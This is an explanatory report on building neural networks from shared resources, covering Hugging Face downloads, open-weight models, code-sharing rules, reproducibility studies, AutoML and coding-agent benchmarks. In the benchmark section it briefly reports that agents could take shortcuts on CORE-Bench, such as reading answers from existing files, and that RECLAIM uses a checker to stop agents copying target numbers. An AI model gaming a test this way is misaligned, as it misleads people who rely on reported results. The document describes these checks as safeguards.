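Downloads are also a poor measure of use for the most downloaded models. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman looked at the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026. A small model for comparing the meanings of sentences came first, with 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the sample's total. The top ten models accounted for about a quarter. Some of this traffic comes from software that repeatedly downloads the same file. For example, one popular program for running language models downloads an old model from Meta whenever its developers run automatic tests.

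Longpre's team reduced this problem by counting at most one download per user per day, using Hugging Face's internal records. Even so, 2,875 models out of the 1.88 million then on the site accounted for 49.6% of downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They also recorded who had published the models:

| Publisher | Share of downloads up to 2022 | Share of downloads in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
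| Individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profit organisations | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |

This suggests that sharing trained models let individuals do what only companies had done before, though part of the shift comes from repackaging. Three groups that mainly convert other people's models into convenient formats had over 22% of the downloads of models less than a year old. Companies still train most of the large models from which others are derived, and the leading ones are increasingly Chinese. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14% of the downloads of recent models.

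NVIDIA is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and the purchase is expected to be completed in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised to keep the site open to all models, frameworks, clouds and makes of chip. Anyone whose licence allows it could copy the models to another site, but somebody would then have to change the many programs, including the botanist's, that fetch a model by its name on Hugging Face.

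### How far downloadable models trail the best

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private and let people use them only over the internet, so a builder who starts from public weights does not start from the best model.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days downloadable models trailed closed ones. He took the best downloadable model's score on an index that combines several tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

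The gap has not closed steadily. Several leading downloadable models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out, including Llama 3.1, which was 71 days behind in July 2024. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap wider.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. For cybersecurity, the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. The gap may be smaller on public tests because some developers tune their models to them, or because the questions ended up in the training data.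 If so, Raschka's estimate of three months may be optimistic for a builder with an unusual task.

For most people who download models, the size of the leading models matters more than the delay. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up 550 GB even at half a byte each. By Longpre's count, the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

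In a survey of 1,411 developers in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the most common obstacle was the cost of computing and infrastructure, named by 27%, while 18% named difficulty with fine-tuning or customising. Skill in adapting a model was therefore not the main problem for this group, but the survey is weak evidence about beginners because the respondents were already developers.

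### What the builder cannot see

Someone who downloads a network instead of writing one from scratch may not know what went into it, or even whether they are allowed to use it. In 2025, 31.2% of downloads were of models with no documented licence, up from 17.3% in the period to 2022, according to Longpre and colleagues.

A model's licence, if it has one, may set unusual conditions. Lambert (2026) lists several in *Open Language Models*. The licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to the model, and the one for Llama 4 requires products to display the words "Built with Llama". Courts have not yet ruled on many of these terms.

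Licence conditions can also get lost when people fine-tune a model and share the result. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 fine-tuned models with their parents and found that about 15% had a different licence, usually a looser one. An early licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, restricts some uses and requires anyone who shares a modified version to include a copy of the agreement. The people who fine-tuned these models most often relabelled them with the Apache or MIT licence, which have no such restrictions. A newcomer who trusts the label could break the original terms without knowing it.

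The training data are becoming harder to trace as well. Models with disclosed and available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in the period to 2022, but about 39% by 2025. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none came with the training data information requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source. Such models are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and run them but outsiders cannot retrace how they were made.

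Because ImageNet is public, the botanist can check whether any of the orchid test photographs were among its 1.28 million training pictures, which would make the score look too good. A person who fine-tunes a recent language model usually can't make that check. They can't tell from 7 billion weights which texts the model was trained on, so they can only try it on examples and look at the answers. Some kinds of model file can also run hidden code when a program loads them, and the documentation tends to get shorter with each generation.

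The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that without access to the data and code, the original developers' choices become defaults for everyone who builds on their work. If a language model's training data contained little Swahili, thousands of models built on it may also be weak in Swahili, and their builders may not know why. The problem is more serious because downloads are concentrated in a small number of models.

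A few projects publish their models' weights, training data and code. Lambert, who helped build one of them, OLMo, also names Pythia and SmolLM. Someone who needs to know what a model was trained on can start with one of these. Retraining it to test a suspicion about the data would still take far more computing than fine-tuning it.

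## What journals and conferences require, and whether it works

Researchers need journals and conferences to accept their papers, so editors and organisers can make publishing the code a condition of acceptance. By 2026 most leading machine learning journals and conferences had some policy on sharing code, though many of these policies require very little.

### Four kinds of rule

The lightest requirement is a code availability statement, a section of the paper where authors state whether readers can have the code, where to find it and on what terms. Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, requires one in any research article whose conclusions depend on new code, according to its policy page, *Our Code Policy*. Authors who can't share their code comply by saying so. The publisher encourages the others to release it through an archive such as Zenodo. A GitHub link alone is not enough,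 because GitHub doesn't give the code a permanent identifier.

Some journals, including the Nature journals, also make authors show their code to the reviewers, the outside experts who judge a paper before publication. This doesn't help unless reviewers look at the code, and Pastrana (2026), in *Supporting Open Code*, reports that only about 25% of reviewers for Springer Nature say they checked it.

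*PLOS Computational Biology* goes further. For papers submitted since 30 March 2021, it requires authors to make their code public when the paper comes out, unless there are legal or ethical restrictions. The journal first surveyed researchers in the field (Cadwallader, Papin and colleagues, 2021, *Collaborating with our community to increase code sharing*). About 70% of their articles involved code, and about a third of those were published without it. So roughly 23 of every 100 articles had unpublished code, but legal or ethical restrictions prevented its release in only about five.

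Public code does not always work, so the most demanding rule is that someone other than the authors must run it. Such checks are rare and usually voluntary. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes two schemes. Some conferences and journals of the Association for Computing Machinery award a "Results Reproduced" badge when an independent team gets the results using the authors' code, and a "Results Replicated" badge when the team gets them without it. Since 2025, the journal *IEEE Access* has awarded a "Code Reviewed" badge if its staff find that the code runs and produces the outputs the authors described.

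Lower-level badges can mislead readers. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers and found that a badge often showed that code was present but didn't guarantee that it would run.

The big machine learning conferences rely mainly on reproducibility checklists, in which authors state, for example, whether they provide code and which hardware they used. NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019, AAAI in 2021 and ICML in 2023. At AAAI, the answers count towards acceptance. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code, but tells reviewers that they are "not required" to read it. ICML promises to consider whether code is available, but lets reviewers ignore the supplementary files that contain it.

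| Journal or conference | Statement or checklist | Code for reviewers | Code for readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature journals in general | Statement | If reviewers ask | Encouraged |
| Nature journals | Statement | Required | Expected, with exceptions |
| *PLOS Computational Biology* | Statement | Authors decide | Required, with exemptions |
| NeurIPS | Checklist | Encouraged | Optional |
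| ICML | Checklist | Optional | Optional |
| AAAI | Checklist | Optional | Optional |

None of these six policies requires anyone to run the code. NeurIPS is stricter in its track for datasets and evaluation methods, where authors have to supply data or code.

### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a program from Google DeepMind and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs. The program predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. The code for its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, was public, but readers could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website. The website allowed ten predictions a day, according to the GGR Newsletter, so a scientist testing the program on 1,000 known structures would have needed 100 days.

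At the time, *Nature* required authors to make code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications", but readers of the AlphaFold 3 paper didn't get the code. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper, didn't get it either, despite asking repeatedly, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and nine other scientists protested to the journal in a letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues), which more than 1,000 scientists signed, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

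*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to cite biosecurity and ethics as reasons for the exception, according to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. DeepMind said that a website balanced access for researchers against its commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs was already using the program to look for drugs. The ASBMB article argues that a journal should apply the same standards to everyone, and that the company could have posted a preprint until it was ready to release the code.

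DeepMind soon promised to release AlphaFold3 within six months. On 11 November 2024, Isomorphic Labs announced that the code and weights were available for academic use. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial purposes, but only academics could get the weights, on request, according to a *Nature* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

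*Nature* already had the rules it needed but didn't apply them. The code came out after scientists objected, and they objected partly because AlphaFold 2 had led them to expect it. The case shows that a written policy may depend on outsiders to enforce it, though we can't tell from one famous paper how often editors make exceptions.

### Before and after the checklists

The evidence for conferences is much better. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyze all 56,800 papers that AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS published from 2014 to 2024. Among papers that weren't purely theoretical, the share with a link to code rose from 13% to 69%, the share using public datasets rose from 68% to 91%, and the share with both rose from 11% to 64%.

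The rise began well before the first checklist. To test whether checklists sped it up, Coakley and colleagues plotted the percentage for each year and fitted one straight line to the years before a conference's checklist and another to the years after. The slope of each line is the average gain in percentage points per year. If a checklist had made more authors share code each year than the existing trend would have, the second line should be steeper. These are the slopes for code:

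| Conference | First year of checklist | Gain per year before | Gain per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 5.04 | 4.91 |
| AAAI | 2021 | 4.47 | 4.42 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | 4.80 | 5.20 |
| ICLR | 2022 (optional statement) | 4.92 | 0.00 |
| ICML | 2023 | 5.67 | 1.42 |

Only IJCAI's line became steeper, and not by much. The team repeated the comparison for six other items, such as public datasets and hardware details. The slope was steeper after the checklist in 15 of the 35 pairs, slightly fewer than the 17 or 18 expected by chance.

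Not every checklist covered every item, which might have hidden an effect. Only 12 of the 26 pairs where the checklist included the item became steeper (46%), compared with three of the nine where it didn't (33%). With so few pairs, chance could easily explain the difference.

The exception was hardware, which authors at all five conferences began describing more often. At NeurIPS, the yearly gain rose from 0.8 points to 11.7. A checklist may work best when authors can comply by adding one sentence, which is much quicker than preparing code for others to use.

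Because the method compares slopes, it can miss a one-time jump. Suppose a checklist raised the share of papers with code by ten points in its first year, and growth then returned to five points a year. The lines before and after would both have a slope of five, so the checklist would appear to have had no effect. Something like this may have happened at NeurIPS in 2019, when the organisers also began encouraging authors to submit code for accepted papers. López-Moreno and her co-authors cite an earlier report that found a substantial increase that year. Slopes also have to flatten as a share approaches 100%, and ICML's second line is based on only two years. The results are therefore evidence against a lasting acceleration, but not against a one-time jump.

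### What the links lead to

Coakley's team counted a paper as sharing code if its text gave a link, but they didn't open the links, which may lead to empty pages. Their language model also overcounted. It classified 81 of 160 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand as sharing code, when the correct number was 74.

Hicsonmez and colleagues followed the links. For papers from 2021 to 2025, they had a language model pick out the address most likely to hold the code, tried to copy the repository, and then had the model look for code inside. Three of their five conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, are also in Coakley's study. For 2024, their counts for these three add up as follows:

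| Stage | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 8,908 | 100% |
| Had a link that looked like code | 7,482 | 84% |
| Repository could be copied | 5,564 | 62% |
| Repository contained code for training or testing | 4,405 | 49% |

That 49% is far below the 69% that Coakley and colleagues report for the same year, partly because Hicsonmez and colleagues included theoretical papers, which often need no code. Their model also sometimes misclassified a link to somebody else's tool as the authors' own code, but most failures came from addresses that had stopped working or had never worked.

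Hicsonmez and colleagues conclude that sharing fell at all five conferences in 2025. Their counts support this for training code, which a builder needs to train the network again. They give less support for a fall in code of any kind:

| Conference | Training code, previous edition | Training code, 2025 | Training or test code, previous edition | Training or test code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
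| CVPR | 43% | 39% | 46% | 44% |
| ICCV (previous edition 2023) | 46% | 35% | 48% | 41% |
| ICLR | 49% | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| ICML | 41% | 39% | 44% | 44% |
| NeurIPS | 47% | 36% | 51% | 49% |

Part of the fall may be temporary or a measurement error. Code for the newest papers had had the least time to appear. At NeurIPS, the share of apparent code links that the researchers failed to copy rose from 25% to 41% in one year, which could mean that more authors gave dead links or that the model picked more wrong ones. But late code often never arrives, and the researchers easily found repositories where the promise of "code coming soon" was more than a year old.

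The two studies are compatible because Coakley's data stop in 2024. Both show that growth had ended at ICLR. Coakley's slope there is zero from 2022, and Hicsonmez's counts give 52% or 53% in every year from 2022 to 2025. The long rise in code sharing seems to have levelled off, but one year of data is too little to establish that a decline has begun.

### Medicine and biology

People in other fields who want to build on a published model often find less code to work with. *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research* (Sharma, Ayyala and colleagues, 2024) examined a random sample of 453 papers published from 2016 to 2021 in eight leading journals of genetics and computational biology. Half of the papers shared none of their analysis code. Among the rest, few also shared their data, and only about one in ten had well-organised code.

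A code availability statement was a fairly good sign that a paper shared its code. Of the 209 papers with a statement, 179 shared code, compared with 47 of the 244 without one. The statement may not have caused the sharing, since authors who have code to offer are more likely to include one.

Sharing is rarer still for deep learning models that read medical scans. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology*, checked every study from 2022 in five leading radiology journals that developed a predictive model. Of the 113 that used deep learning, 25 published their training code, and only 13 (11.5%) provided a model that another hospital could run on its own scans. Running a model requires its trained weights and usually the code to run them. A hospital can't recreate the weights from the training code because it doesn't have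 the original patients' scans.

Studies that used older statistical methods did much better. Of 120 that used regression, 88 gave readers enough information to apply the model. A regression model may have only five or ten numbers, which fit in a table in the paper, so reporting the results in the usual way also shares the model. A deep network has millions of numbers and needs a separate file.

A journal's rule on sharing code may not make usable models more available. *Radiology* has required authors to share code, but 2 of its 21 deep learning studies had a usable model, about the same rate as the 8 of 75 in *European Radiology*. A rule that covers only code omits the model's weights, which are the hardest part to rebuild.

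### Whether shared code makes results repeatable

Public code could still fail to reproduce the published results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 30 of the most cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight that needed data or equipment they couldn't get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the others. For seven studies, they had the data and at least some of the original code. For the other 15, they had only the data and wrote the code themselves.

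| What the team had | Studies | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The team at least partly reproduced 86% of the studies with code and data, and 33% of those with data only. The label "fully reproduced" is generous, because it covers only the experiments that the team completed, and they completed every experiment in just three of the 22 studies. They counted one of the six successes with code after running only one of its ten experiments.

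Messy code did little harm, because the team could cope with missing parts, poor instructions and uncertainty about which version the authors had used. Problems with data were more serious. The team failed whenever the dataset online didn't match the one in the paper, as happened in five studies, or the paper didn't explain how the authors had divided their data for training and testing, as happened in four.

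With so few studies, the percentages are very uncertain. If the one failure among the seven had succeeded, the rate would have been 100% instead of 86%. The usual 95% range is 49% to 97% for 6 out of 7 and 15% to 58% for 5 out of 15, so the two overlap. If code made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. Authors who publish their code may also do more careful work, which would make their results easier to reproduce even without the code.

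Other teams have had much less success with shared code. Gundersen and colleagues cite three teams that ran the original code and got the published results in only 25%, 26% and 32% of cases. The 25% comes from eight papers on language processing. Gundersen's team wrote missing code themselves and counted partial successes, which probably explains some of the difference. The biomedical notebooks in Samuel and Mietchen's study had an even lower success rate, though nobody repaired those by hand.

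Coakley and colleagues nevertheless used the 86% and 33% to estimate how much AI research is reproducible. In 2024, 64% of papers had public code and data, and another 27% had public data only, so the estimate is

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.64

or 64%, up from 28% in 2014. (It is a coincidence that this equals the share of papers with code and data.) Using the lowest values from the two ranges gives 35%, and using the highest gives 78%. Even that spread leaves out some of the uncertainty. The two rates come from famous papers published between 2012 and 2016, and the calculation applies them to ordinary papers in 2024. It also treats every link as working code. Coakley's team describe the estimate as highly uncertain and say that they know of no better data. The rise since 2014 is more believable than the figure of 64%, because it depends mainly on how many more papers now link to code.

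In 2019, Edward Raff tried to program the methods in 255 machine learning papers from their descriptions, without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up, and he succeeded with 63.5% of the papers. When the authors answered his questions, the rate rose to about 85%. Readable writing and clear details helped most.

Raff's rate is nearly twice the 33% that Gundersen's team managed when they wrote the code themselves, but the tests were different. Raff worked for years rather than 40 hours per paper, and he chose papers related to a software library he had written, so he already knew many of the methods. Gundersen and colleagues think his figure is too high for machine learning as a whole. Still, his work shows that an expert with enough time can often reproduce a paper's results without the original code. A newcomer usually can't,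 so shared code matters more for lowering the skill barrier than for checking results.

Checking a result without the original code has an advantage, because rerunning a program repeats any mistake in it, while writing a new one probably won't. Chris Drummond, a long-standing critic of code requirements, goes further and argues, in Hicsonmez and colleagues' summary, that reproducibility is not essential to science and that compulsory code would lead to papers being judged only on narrow technical criteria. That is an argument against rejecting good ideas for lack of code, but it does little to help a reader who wants to use the method.

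### Whether rules or custom did more

At machine learning conferences, custom probably did more than rules to get researchers to share code. The share of papers with code was already growing by four to six percentage points a year before each conference introduced a checklist, and it didn't grow faster afterwards. Researchers had other reasons to share it. Their colleagues expected it, papers with code were cited more, and some researchers refuse to compare their work with any paper that lacks code. The statistician David Donoho argues that easy reuse drives progress. Custom explains the release of AlphaFold 3's code better than *Nature*'s policy does.

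Rules may matter more in fields where sharing is less usual. In Sharma's sample, the odds that a paper shared code were 2.3 times as high in journals that required it as in journals that only encouraged it. The highest rate was at *Bioinformatics*, which required code and where 88.3% of authors shared it. The lowest was at *Nucleic Acids Research*, which encouraged sharing and where 18.6% did. But people who write software for a living are more likely to publish in *Bioinformatics* in the first place. In most of the other journals that required code, only about half the papers had it, which means many authors ignored the rule and were still published.

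Sharma and colleagues also cite a case in which the share of papers with code rose from 53% in 2019 to 61% in 2020 and 73% in 2021. It reached 87% in 2022, after a new requirement took effect. The requirement may have helped, since the 14-point gain in 2022 was the largest of the three, but most of the rise came earlier.

All 205 research articles that *Nature Computational Science* had published since its launch in 2021 shared their code publicly, according to Pastrana, a vice president at the publisher. No other journal or conference here comes close to 100%. The journal requires authors to give reviewers the code but only encourages public release. This written rule is weaker than the one at *PLOS Computational Biology*, but the journal's editors work with authors individually and offer them a service that packages code so that reviewers can run it. A journal about computing also attracts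 authors who are used to sharing.

Most conferences have too many papers for that kind of attention, but Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that a reviewer at least confirm, before the conference begins, that each repository contains the promised software. A program can do most of this checking, as one did in their study. It would have flagged 1,159 repositories from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 that had neither training nor test code. Hicsonmez and colleagues also suggest that reviewers recalculate a paper's scores from the model's saved answers, which doesn't require the authors to reveal the model. Five experienced reviewers tried this on two examples. The simpler one took about five minutes and the harder one 45 minutes to an hour.

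## Building models without writing the code

Shared code still leaves the builder some programming to do. The botanist who adapted a downloaded network to recognise orchids had to write a training loop and fix any errors in it. Software can now do this programming too. Automated machine learning (AutoML) tools take labelled examples and search for a model and settings that suit them. Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct programs from instructions in ordinary language.

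### Searching for a model automatically

In a typical AutoML tool, the user uploads labelled images and clicks a button. The software picks a network design and settings, trains the network, scores it on validation images, and repeats the process with a different design or settings. *Democratizing Artificial Intelligence Imaging Analysis With Automated Machine Learning* (Thirunavukarasu, Elangovan and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways of choosing what to try next. Grid search tries every combination on a list, and random search picks combinations at random. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict which settings are worth trying. Evolutionary search makes small changes to the best designs it has found and keeps the changes that raise the score.

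Bengio's five settings with six values each make 7,776 combinations. At ten minutes per training run, grid search, which tries them all, would take 54 days. But the user only needs a good combination, and trying 60 at random takes ten hours. The chance that none of the 60 is among the best 5% is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A platform can also shorten each run by starting from a trained network. One ophthalmologist with no coding experience built classifiers this way on Google's and Amazon's platforms (*Automated machine learning model for fundus image classification by health-care professionals*).

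Thirunavukarasu's team compared 19 AutoML platforms for images and found that 13 required no code. Of those 13, nine charged for use, two did not let users export the finished model, and five allowed export only to certain devices. Users still have to collect and label the data, and find images from another source for a final test. The team advises users to divide the data into training and test sets themselves, because some platforms don't show which images went into each set.

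### Physicians who built their own classifiers

In 2019, Livia Faes and colleagues tested whether people without coding experience could use such a tool. The tool was Google Cloud AutoML Vision, according to Eye News. Two physicians studied the basics for ten hours and then built classifiers from five public datasets, according to Health Imaging's *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images*. The datasets contained retinal photographs, cross-sectional retinal scans, pictures of skin lesions, chest X-rays of children, and chest X-rays of adults.

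These are the ranges of scores on test images from the same datasets. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model finds, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly identifies as healthy. The last column summarises how well the model finds cases without raising false alarms, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Task | Sensitivity | Specificity | Area under the precision-recall curve |
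|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 73.3–97% | 67–100% | 0.87–1.00 |
| More than two categories | 38–100% | 67–100% | 0.57–1.00 |

The best scores were close to those specialists had published for similar tasks. But on images from elsewhere, the best model found only 49% of the cases it should have flagged, and only 52% of the cases it did flag were real. Faes and colleagues could not test all their models on outside data, and warned that their results might be too optimistic. They said the same was true of leading deep learning studies by specialists. In an editorial, Tom Pollard of MIT and colleagues worried that people who skip the mathematics and statistics could build misleading models and harm patients.

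Later studies show the same strengths, but few test the models on outside data. In *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* (2026), a classifier built without code detected 91% of the glaucoma cases that needed referral, but only on images from its own dataset. A review of automated tools for predicting diabetes, *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning* (2026), found that few studies used outside data and that scores sometimes fell on that data.

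Some no-code models did stay accurate on new data. *No-Code Platform-Based Deep-Learning Models for Prediction of Colorectal Polyp Histology* (2022) reports consistent accuracy on several outside datasets, and its best no-code model beat the best one built by traditional methods. One of the no-code models took about three minutes to train. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), clinicians who wrote no code built a model that performed about as well as a well-known one by expert engineers, and they also tested it on a separate group of patients. These tools can replace much of the engineering, but a model's performance in another hospital depends more on the data, even when specialists write the code.

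The physicians in these studies had set out to test the tools, whereas Tambe (2025), in *Workforce Reskilling for AI*, looked at ordinary employees, using online professional profiles from large public companies for 2015 to 2021. Among non-technical staff whose jobs involve making decisions, no-code tools for AI and data science had spread further than tools that require code. Tambe says ease of use explains this only if the two kinds of tool do the same job, and they may not. His examples of no-code tools include Tableau, a program for exploring and charting data, so the study provides little evidence about neural networks in particular.

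Tambe also found that investors valued a company's spending on AI and data science about 15% more highly when these skills were unusually widespread among its experts in other fields. The difference disappeared when he compared each company only with itself over time, so companies where the skills were widespread may have had other qualities that investors liked.

### How an agent trains a network

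A coding agent does not need a menu of designs. Suppose the botanist types: "Train a classifier for the five orchids in this folder, and keep a fifth of the photographs for validation." The agent lists the files and finds one subfolder per species. It writes a Python script that downloads ResNet-50, prepares the photographs and trains a new last layer. When it runs the script, this message appears:

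```
RuntimeError: output with shape [1, 224, 224] doesn't match
the broadcast shape [3, 224, 224]
```

The agent checks the photographs and finds that some are black and white. These have one brightness value per pixel, but the script is trying to subtract three averages, for red, green and blue. The agent changes one line:

```
image = Image.open(path)                  # before
image = Image.open(path).convert("RGB")   # after
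```

On the next run, training finishes and the script prints a validation accuracy of, say, 81%. The agent then unfreezes some of the earlier layers, lowers the learning rate and trains again, keeping the new version if the accuracy rises. It continues until the accuracy stops improving or time runs out.

*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools to inspect data, edit code, run experiments and read the validation score. This loop corrects faults that stop the program or lower the score. If a botanist has swapped the names of two species throughout the data, the loop won't catch the mistake, because the script will still run and the score will look fine.

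### How well agents do

*Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026), *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) and *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) give recent results for three tests with different ideas of success:

| Test | The agent's job | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Build models for 75 past contests | A score that would have won a medal | 80.0% |
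| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Rerun the published code of 39 papers | Correct answers about the output | 100% |
| RECLAIM, with code, data and weights | Reproduce a paper's main result | The published number, within a set tolerance | 41% |
| RECLAIM, without code | The same, after writing the code | The same | 15% |

OpenAI created MLE-bench from Kaggle contests. A person would need less than two hours for the easiest and more than ten for the hardest, according to *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026). The standard rules allow an agent 24 hours on one graphics card, and the first reference system, using OpenAI's o1-preview model, won medals in 16.9% of the contests (*ScienceFlow*, 2026). By August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had won medals in 73.3% with the Opus 4.8 model. Praxist, a system that runs many agents and passes on what they learn, reached 80.0% and cost about $41 per contest,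 compared with $512 for Claude Code. The company that built Praxist ran both tests.

Medals are a crude measure of an agent's performance. In a contest to spot cactuses in aerial photographs, 150 teams had a perfect score of 1.0. *MLE-World* (2026) points out that an agent that scored 0.99996 therefore won no medal, although it beat 87.7% of the entries.

CORE-Bench tests something closer to what a newcomer does with somebody else's repository. The agent receives a paper's code, data and introductory notes, but no instructions for running them, and has to install the right libraries and produce the results. One agent solved all 39 tasks and the next four solved 38 each. Princeton HAL had already declared an earlier version solved on its leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*. Nadgir's team found that 20 tasks in that version allowed shortcuts, such as reading an answer from an existing file, and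 fixed them before running the new tests.

The result is still much better than the 5.6% of biomedical notebooks that gave the same results when Samuel and Mietchen reran them automatically. But CORE-Bench contains only papers whose code somebody had already run successfully, so no task fails because of missing data. In a small randomised trial with 20 other papers, people working with an agent finished in less than half the time of people working alone. A fifth of those working alone did not finish within the three-hour limit.

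Rebuilding a paper is harder. PaperBench, an earlier test, asked agents to rebuild 20 papers from the ICML 2024 conference without the authors' code, and gave credit for each part of the work using detailed criteria that the authors had helped write. RECLAIM uses 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and asks agents to reproduce one number from each. For example, one paper reports that its method correctly classifies 79.42% of a set of satellite images, and the agent has to reach that accuracy in its own experiment. A second AI system checks the logs to make sure the agent didn't copy the number.

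Salunkhe and colleagues tested how well AI agents could reproduce papers. The best agent they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of 34 papers when the code, data and weights were all public. It reproduced 9 of 33 when it had to train the model itself, and 4 of 33 when it also had to write the code. Another agent, Muse Spark 1.2, reproduced 5 of 33 when it had to do both. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the best available agents would probably have done better. An average attempt cost $12.21, including time on the graphics card.

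Agents do less well when the goal is more open-ended. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model led a test of five language model research tasks in September, with a score of 35.03%.

All these tests measure what agents can do, but they provide little evidence about who can use them. Few documented cases exist of non-specialists training a network with an agent, whereas physicians in the AutoML studies did it without code. The closest example is in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5, which reports that the related model Mythos 5 trained a network with only "high-level human input". The network outperformed one from a recent paper in *Science* that was 100 times larger. The AI needed little guidance, but a newcomer might not have known what guidance to give.

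### Whether frameworks and Python still matter

Agents use the same tools as people. The sample contest solution in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* is a Python file that loads its tables with pandas. When an agent trains a network, it relies on a framework to compute the gradient and call the kernels, because rewriting those parts would be slow and could introduce mistakes.

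Agents also depend on shared code. In RECLAIM, 58 of the 73 successful attempts ran the authors' own main program, compared with 160 of 299 failed ones. Installation problems still caused 24 of the 400 attempts to fail. Some needed packages had no ready-made version for the test computer's processors. DeepSeek's agent solved this on one paper by rebuilding the package from its source code, which few beginners could do.

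Agents may favour established tools because they learned to program from public code, much of which uses PyTorch. A builder who doesn't specify a framework will then tend to get PyTorch, and publishing the result adds another example for future models to learn from. This could strengthen the cycle that Barham and Isard described, in which popular operations get all the attention. But an agent can read the manual of an unfamiliar framework in seconds, which makes switching easier than it was for people who had spent months learning TensorFlow. There is no good direct evidence yet on which effect is stronger. A fair test would give agents the same tasks in an old framework and a new one, and compare how often they succeed.

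Even when an agent writes the script, it helps that many people can read Python, since somebody may have to check it.

### More code than finished software

AI coding tools increase the amount of code programmers write more than the amount of finished software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. They matched each programmer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

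In *AI boosts worker productivity* (Eastwood, 2026), a summary from the MIT Sloan School of Management, the researchers blame the human steps that follow, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the code from the stage before with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human work. For a single stage, with equal weights chosen here for simplicity, the formula is

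output = (½ · code⁻³ + ½ · work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If code and work both start at 1, output is also 1. With 2.8 times as much code and the same amount of work, output rises to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26.

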